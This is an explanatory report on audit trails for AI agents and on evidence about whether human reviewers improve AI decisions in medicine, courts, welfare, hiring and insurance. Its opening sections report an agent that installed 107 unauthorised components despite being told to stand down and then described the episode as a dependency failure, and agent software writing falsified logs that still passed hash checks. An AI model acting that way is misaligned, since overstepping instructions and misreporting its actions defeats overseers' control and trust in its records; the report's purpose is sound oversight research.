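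Agents also make it harder to record human interventions. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes logging every approval, override and correction, which would also help an organisation measure how well its reviewers perform. But often the agent's own software writes the approval entry. In an example Zhao constructed, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that an employee clicked to confirm one email, and the mail server shows that it was sent. But the firm's policy also requires a separate server to hold a permission that a person approved beforehand and that names the recipient and the attachment. That server holds no such permission for this email. The click proves only that the interface registered a confirmation under that employee's account.

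Designers disagree about whether to keep the reasoning that many models write before they act. The *Singapore Consensus* asks developers to log it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary material, and the model company's terms may forbid keeping it. The reasoning also has limited value as evidence, because the same model wrote it and may have omitted what led to the action.

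An agent's later account of an incident has the same weakness. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reconstructs a case in which an agent installed 107 unauthorised software components, although another agent had told it to stand down. In a later message, the first agent described the episode as a technical failure caused by a missing dependency. The investigators established what had happened from system logs, messages between the agents and configuration files. An organisation that may lawfully keep an agent's written reasoning can use it for leads, but should check each lead against what the tools received and did.

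### How well readers can reconstruct events

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the best test so far. They ran five coding agents on 14 programming tasks, then gave three AI models and a panel of human volunteers the logs, the failing test from before each run and the final change to the code. These readers had to say what the agent did, what fault it addressed and whether anyone had altered the log.

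With the logs, the three models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. Five volunteers read one log for each of the 14 tasks, and the majority named the fault in 11 of them.

They were much worse at noticing false logs. The researchers made one careful change to each of 115 logs, removing, rewriting or inventing a passage. The model that best distinguished altered logs from genuine ones flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. The volunteers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals.

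The researchers then made one agent's software write false logs as it ran, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain they had added to the software verified every time, because the entries were false from the start.

A second log, kept outside the agent's software, worked far better. It recorded every message to and from the model, every program started and every file changed. Under rules they had fixed in advance, the researchers compared the two logs in both directions and detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

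Logs can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, sometimes rejected a reply from the model, for instance because it contained several tool calls at once. It logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This left gaps in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the logs showed that anything was missing.

These tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the volunteers were not professional investigators. A hospital incident might involve months of records from three companies, and nobody appears to have tested a case like that. Still, the results suggest that a hospital that lets an agent order blood tests should routinely compare the agent's log with the laboratory's own list of orders.

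### Cause, privacy, cost and missing records

A trail can show that missed follow-ups became more common after 9 June, but not that the shorter template caused the increase, because clinicians may also have become busier that month. If the vendor keeps old versions, investigators can run the same visits through both templates, several times each since a model's drafts vary. If drafts from the old template include the follow-up far more often, the shorter template is a likely cause. Investigators would still need to ask why clinicians did not notice the omissions.

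Privacy is a harder problem because the details that help investigators most are often the most sensitive. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging digests and redacted summaries, and keeping the full text in a more tightly controlled store. They also warn against using logs to watch staff. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that encrypts sensitive text and calculates each entry's digest from other fields, so the organisation can later make the text unreadable without breaking the chain. Investigators would then know that an event took place but could no longer read its contents, so the erasure date has to allow enough time for harm to be discovered.

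Records are likely to cost more in staff time than in storage, since a busy system can produce millions of entries. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, each event took 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds to record, so a million events would fill roughly half a gigabyte, though full prompts and documents take more space. Well-defined fields help reduce the staff time. In one of the prototype's invented incidents, a text search for the relevant safety check returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct entry. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

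Missing upstream records are the hardest gap for a hospital to close. If the model company changes its model without notice, neither the vendor's records nor the hospital's will show it. The vendor can partly compensate by sending the same invented visits to the model every night and logging the drafts. A sudden difference would then show roughly when something changed. The model company may also have useful evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls and found that every one matched their outside log exactly. A vendor could ask for the same access in its contract, and should find out how long the model company keeps those copies.

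## Whether human review improves on AI alone, and the evidence from medicine

An audit trail can show that a clinician signed a draft that left out a follow-up, but not how likely she was to notice the omission. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people perform with AI, and medicine has some of the largest trials. Many of the results seem to conflict because the researchers compared different things.

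### Three comparisons

Claims that doctors do better "with AI" are usually based on a comparison with doctors working alone. Finding out whether the doctors add anything to the AI requires comparing the pair with the AI alone. A stricter test compares the pair with either the doctors or the AI alone, whichever does better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe two tasks from one set of experiments, in which people saw an AI prediction before they decided. The results, in percentages of correct answers, show how much the choice of comparison matters:

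| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Pair against person | Pair against AI | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +17 | +9 |

People were much better at spotting fake reviews with the AI's help, but they still made more mistakes than the AI alone. In the bird task, people and the AI together did better than either did alone.

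If a doctor must make the decision anyway, the hospital needs to know whether adding AI improves on the doctor alone. If the AI will run anyway and the hospital is deciding whether to pay for a reviewer, it should compare AI plus reviewer with AI alone. If the hospital can choose any arrangement, it is useful to compare the pair with whichever performs better alone. There are also reasons other than accuracy to have a reviewer. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that a person may make a decision easier to explain or contest, provided she understands it and has the authority to change it.

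Whether a reviewer improves on the AI's accuracy depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers detect and correct, and on the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Suppose an AI system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the reviewer catches 50% of its errors. She corrects 50 errors, but if she also wrongly changes 6% of the correct outputs, she adds 54, and the pair does slightly worse than the AI alone.

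If an AI's accuracy is *a*, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *w* of its correct outputs, their combined accuracy is *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*. This means *c* must be more than nine times *w* when the AI is 90% accurate, and more than 99 times *w* when it is 99% accurate. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary scan, so review may be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy.

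### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias lowers the catch rate because a reviewer may accept a wrong suggestion or fail to look for something the AI did not flag. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, which turns correct outputs into wrong ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence.

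Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore make them catch more errors but also wrongly change more correct outputs. They need a way to distinguish good advice from bad.

Wrong advice can also mislead doctors when they think it comes from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

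### Average results across experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

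On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). Adding a person made the result worse when the AI alone was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

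Organisations often adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff. This makes human review awkward, because the reviewer is supposed to correct a system that outperforms her.

The kind of task also mattered. Combinations had a disadvantage on decisions with a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and a small advantage on tasks that involved creating content (*g* = 0.19), though that advantage could be due to chance. Drafting a visit note is closer to creating content, but checking whether its plan covers every abnormal result is closer to a decision. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

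These experiments tested older systems, and the loss may have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the loss again in an almost entirely new set of 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

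The second of those figures is less reliable, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments in both syntheses, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular clinic.

In the newer synthesis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that other features of those experiments may explain the difference. In the earlier set, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. Over 95% of the systems in that set had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is what organisations usually mean by a human in the loop.

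### Leaving the worst advice alone

Sele and Chugunova (2024) examined that arrangement more closely in *Putting a human in the loop*. In an experiment in autumn 2021, they asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background. They could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were typically wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points. The two estimates for each pupil were almost identical.

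In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to a group that could use an algorithm only by handing over the prediction completely, and 184 to a group that could adjust the algorithm's estimate before submitting it. People in the first group chose the algorithm 66% of the time. In the second group, the figure was 7 percentage points higher, and people felt more confident in their predictions.

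Participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. They were less likely to change the estimates with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. Sele and Chugunova write in their summary for Oxford Law Blogs that the reviewers failed as an emergency brake. The possibility of review had made people more willing to use the algorithm but had not made its results safer.

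However, the reviewers were unlikely to succeed because they had no expertise, no facts that the model lacked and no feedback on earlier predictions. A clinician who has just examined a patient knows things that are not in the record, so the experiment's results apply better to reviewers who see only what the AI saw.

### Reading mammograms when the AI is wrong

Radiologists' expertise only partly protects them from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Sánchez reviews, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked. The researchers had made up the suggestions but presented them as coming from a new AI system. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

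The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done unaided. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than in a real screening system, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

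Dratsch told Imaging Technology News (2023) that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions, though the experiment did not test this. Some participants in the Houston focus groups made a similar prediction about clinicians.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a real AI product made by Lunit with ten experienced readers from the English breast screening programme. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (about ten) without the AI and 39% (five or six) with it. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases when using the AI.

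In another 14 cases, the AI had flagged a healthy breast. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI and 21% without it. One possible reason is that readers can check the specific place the AI marked, but have nothing to question when a mark is missing. All readers used the AI in the second round, so the order may have affected the results, although having already seen the cases should have helped them.

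The missed cancers are the closer parallel for the hospital group, because a draft that leaves out a follow-up test contains no suspicious sentence for the clinician to examine. If she reacts as these readers did, she may overlook some results that she would have followed up if she had written the plan herself.

### A screening trial that changed the readers' work

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together also comes from mammography. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with an AI system, Transpara 1.7. The system scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that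 scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

Sánchez's review gives the detection results. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and had 44% less reading to do. Finding more cancers at screening would be less reassuring if others then surfaced between appointments. The final analysis, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, appeared in January 2026 and covered these "interval" cancers:

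| Outcome | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the first row as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial established that interval cancers did not increase by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set. The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

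MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show how much the radiologists added. It does show that a screening programme can shift some of its radiologists' effort to the riskiest cases and find more cancers with less work. A hospital that added the same AI without changing how it assigns its radiologists' work might not get the same result.

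### Doctors and advice from language models

Diagnosis from a written case is less tightly defined than reading a mammogram, and the results are less favourable. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases in late 2023 and randomly gave half of them access to GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written poor prompts, kept to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

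Later trials tested what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor worked through six cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

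Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Because that gap is averaged over all six cases, the loss on the three faulty ones was about twice as large if the sound advice helped both groups equally. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did. Since every doctor had both the training and access to advice, the trial can't show whether training helps or whether faulty advice is worse than none.

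In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) compared doctors working with and without AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The unaided doctors could not look anything up, which favours the AI in this comparison. One of the researchers also works for the assistant's maker.

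When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference may be due to chance. A clinician who agrees with a mistaken AI may have made the same mistake without it, as some doctors in the second group did, so investigators cannot treat agreement alone as proof of automation bias.

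*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with a newer model, GPT-5.1, which found that over-reliance can be reduced. In this trial, 72 doctors trained in using AI also received faulty advice in three of six cases. Some saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a warning light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

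These were all simulations. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they caught.

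### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A reviewer also has to stay good enough at the task to recognise a mistake. Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence on this. In a 2020 trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible growths during the examination, compared with 40.4% without the software.

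Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The doctors may have come to rely on the software's prompts. But the study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

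A prospective Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a system called GI Genius (software version 2). They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
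|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software and then returned to about their earlier level. Experienced doctors showed no significant change. Based on the confidence interval, a fall as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely for them, but a drop from 28% to about 23% is still possible. Two studies with different measures are not enough to settle the question. A hospital would learn more about its own staff by occasionally measuring how they perform without AI.

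### What separates the successes from the failures

No trial has varied all the relevant conditions one at a time, so any explanation is partly a guess. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits most of the clinical results, though not the cancers that Lunit's system failed to mark.

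An independent first reading should help with those, because the reader searches the whole image before she learns what the AI found. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI served as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement outperformed conventional reading. An independent first reading also lets researchers measure clinicians' reliance on the AI, because they can see when its advice changes a clinician's mind. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which clinicians recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's. But an independent reading takes time, and MASAI succeeded even though its radiologists could see the AI's marks.

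Reviewers also need to know how often the AI is wrong, and on which cases. The warning lights in the GPT-5.1 trial gave doctors an estimate of this for each case. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis before independent researchers had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that a study published in 2021 found the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor could not have worked out these error rates by seeing one patient at a time.

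Feedback serves a similar purpose. Sele and Chugunova's participants never learned which of their adjustments had made things worse. The staff of a screening programme eventually learn which cancers its readers missed, although in MASAI this took two years of follow-up. Clinicians who use the hospital's drafting assistant don't find out which follow-ups they missed unless the patient safety office tells them.

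Workload may matter as much as any of these. MASAI removed the second reading for cases the AI rated low-risk, which left more time for difficult cases. Many other arrangements add work. The assistant in the Spanish simulation lengthened consultations by 10.7%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in Taib and colleagues' study, cases with four or more AI prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. If the hospital group gives its clinicians a minute for each draft, a similar increase would take up a good part of that time.

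### What newer models may change

Newer models have replaced most of the systems in these trials and probably make fewer mistakes, but the errors that remain may be harder for people to notice. *Performance across different versions* compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version improved mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding. It gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of the cancers that surfaced between screenings, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

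Rare errors are a separate problem. The mammography experiments had errors in 30% to 47% of cases, and the trials of faulty advice had them in half. People who see errors that often have a reason to stay alert. Suppose a clinician has 20 visits a week that need follow-up for an abnormal result. She will see about one omission a week if the assistant omits 6% of these follow-ups, but only about one a year if a newer version omits 0.1%. None of these trials measured how well doctors catch errors that rare.

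Patients could still be much safer with the newer version. If clinicians caught 50% of omissions with the older version and only 10% with the newer one, the number they missed in 10,000 such visits would drop from 300 to nine. With the newer version they would catch only one omission, and finding it would take about 111 hours of checking at 40 seconds per draft, the time used in the vendor's invented test. The group might reasonably decide to spend that time elsewhere, but only if it keeps measuring the omission rate, because an update could raise it again after clinicians have stopped checking.

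## What human review adds in courts, welfare offices, hiring and insurance

Bail courts and employers get much less feedback on their decisions than a breast screening programme does. A judge who keeps someone in jail never finds out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released, and a recruiter seldom hears how a rejected applicant did elsewhere. Yet the law often treats human involvement as enough protection. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges keep discretion over how to use them.

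### A randomised trial of risk scores for bail

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool meant to help with this decision, uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

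In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a trial that randomly determined whether the judge saw the PSA's output. They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who went on to commit a new crime, and demanding bail from someone who would not have committed one.

The second kind of error can't be identified in any single case, because nobody knows what a person who had to post bail would have done without it. Random assignment still lets us compare how often the error occurs with and without the scores. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would commit no crime if released. If the judge releases 600 of these people when using the scores and 580 without them, then 20 fewer people face unnecessary bail when the judge uses the scores, whatever the unknown number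 is.

The scores made no significant difference to either kind of error. The judge made the same choice as the PSA in just under 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, but the judge did not become noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

Using the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail orders more often than the judge's decisions did, as would using Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each person. The rates of releases followed by a new crime generally did not differ significantly. Whether the judge is preferable to the PSA therefore depends partly on how bad one considers each kind of error. The researchers calculated that the judge is better if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show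 which is better.

In this trial, the judge did better than the algorithm in one respect and was not measurably worse in any other. The results come from interim data in one county. The PSA is also a simple points system, so a better tool might have helped more.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a much larger study, reached a less favorable conclusion about judges. It examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason and did in 18% of cases. They detained about 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing, and released more than half of those it recommended detaining.

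Some judges are more lenient than the algorithm, but that does not make them worse at predicting who will offend, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested had the court instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. Some of those people had been jailed, so how they would have behaved if released was unknown. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

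By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did and for apparently similar defendants, but made better use of facts that the algorithm didn't take into account. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs that court staff had noted in the file. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to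 mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

These findings can be reconciled with the Wisconsin trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA by its actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness and compared only how well judges and the algorithm ranked people by risk. An algorithm could rank defendants better than most judges and still recommend bail too often. In that case, a court would gain more by changing the cut-off than by telling judges to follow the recommendations.

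Overrides can also be unfair. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). In Virginia, however, judges who departed from a sentencing tool spared young people some of the longer sentences it would have produced.

Automation bias seems to be a smaller problem in courts than in the medical experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges and found that they often override the tools, that the tools have at most modest effects on decisions, and that there is no evidence of over-reliance. In Virginia, the tool's influence shrank over time. However, most of these studies come from the United States and cover only a few tools.

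### Reading a low override rate

Elsewhere, officials almost never overrule the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff could reject the result, but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

The override rate alone cannot establish that reviewers are rubber-stamping, although it looks that way here. In the earlier notation, the override rate is (1 − *a*)*c* + *aw*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch and *w* is the share of correct outputs they spoil. If reviewers spoil no correct outputs, the rate is 1% when the AI is right 99% of the time and they catch every error. It is also 1% when the AI is right only 70% of the time and they catch one error in 30.

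In Poland, the algorithm's accuracy is not a plausible explanation. *Are the Algorithms Misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the profiling algorithm failed basic methodological standards, using unreliable data and misapplying a psychometric model. Staff were also critical of it, and in an official evaluation 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work.

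But some staff exercised judgement in ways the statistics did not capture. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes employees who worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. They could do this easily because they turned each person's spoken answers into choices from a list. A person might mention both poor health and a lack of transport when asked about the main obstacle to finding work, and the clerk could enter whichever led to the more useful group. The record would then show the clerk accepting the computer's result, when the clerk had chosen it. This may have helped the applicant, but an auditor could not learn from the log who had made the decision or why.

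Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending, among other things. Professionals interview each prisoner every six months and enter what they find. About 100 validators then decide whether the resulting risk level is appropriate. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports a senior official's estimate that the validators agree with it in at least 95% of cases.

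In data from 2014, RisCanvi had given a medium or high rating to 77% of the prisoners who reoffended and a low rating to 57% of those who did not. Because few prisoners reoffended, 82% of those rated medium or high did not reoffend. This does not mean the validators should have overruled all those ratings, because a prisoner can be a real risk and never reoffend, and the validators may have had no way to tell who would. Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, considers it about as accurate as human experts, so more overrides might not have improved decisions.

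The rates from these settings show how little frequency reveals about quality:

| Setting | Share of decisions that depart from the algorithm | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Just under 1% | Unsound algorithm; some staff worked around it |
| Catalan prisons | 5% or less, by an official's estimate | Tool about as accurate as experts; no test of the overrides |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | 18% | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
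| Bail, Dane County, with scores | About 25% | No significant change in errors |

In the Wisconsin trial, the judge's decisions matched nearly 70% of the recommendations the judge had not seen, so most of the agreement in cases where the judge did see them was probably not deference. Likewise, if the hospital group's clinicians leave 95% of the assistant's drafts unchanged, its safety office cannot interpret that figure without knowing how many drafts were right or what the clinicians would have written themselves.

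### Caseworkers who noticed wrong scores

The strongest evidence that officials can catch an algorithm's errors in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

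The tool had changed the workers' decisions, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A likely reason is that they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

The fault created an unusually good natural test because staff did not know that anyone would check how they handled the errors. But it tested only their response to miscalculated scores, which can clash with the facts in the file. A score that reflects a long-standing bias in those facts may look reasonable to a reviewer.

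Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm overemphasised the family's history and lacked information about its present circumstances. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, which shows independent judgement but also means the tool may add little. The transcripts do not show whether the caseworkers were right.

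### Following unfair advice in hiring and lending

Bias is harder for a reviewer to catch than a miscalculated score. A recruiter who sees an AI system rank one qualified applicant above another has no reason to object. Someone may notice the bias only after hundreds of decisions, by counting how often the system ranked white applicants or men higher.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested how biased AI recommendations affect people's hiring choices. They asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified applicants for 16 kinds of job, with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers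 with nothing at stake, so the exact figure may not apply to professional recruiters.

EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor, summarises experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that safeguard, and others decided without AI. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests.

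If reviewers follow fair and unfair advice equally, an employer will probably reduce discrimination more by correcting the system than by adding a reviewer. Giving reviewers more freedom can also lead to worse hiring. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which hiring managers who often overruled a test's recommendations made worse hires. To guard against bias, an employer needs someone to examine the pattern of decisions, which no recruiter can see from a single pair of applicants.

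### Doctors who sign insurance denials

US health insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for, and many denials require a doctor's approval. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that flagged claims where the test or procedure did not match the diagnosis. Doctors could then reject these claims in batches. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

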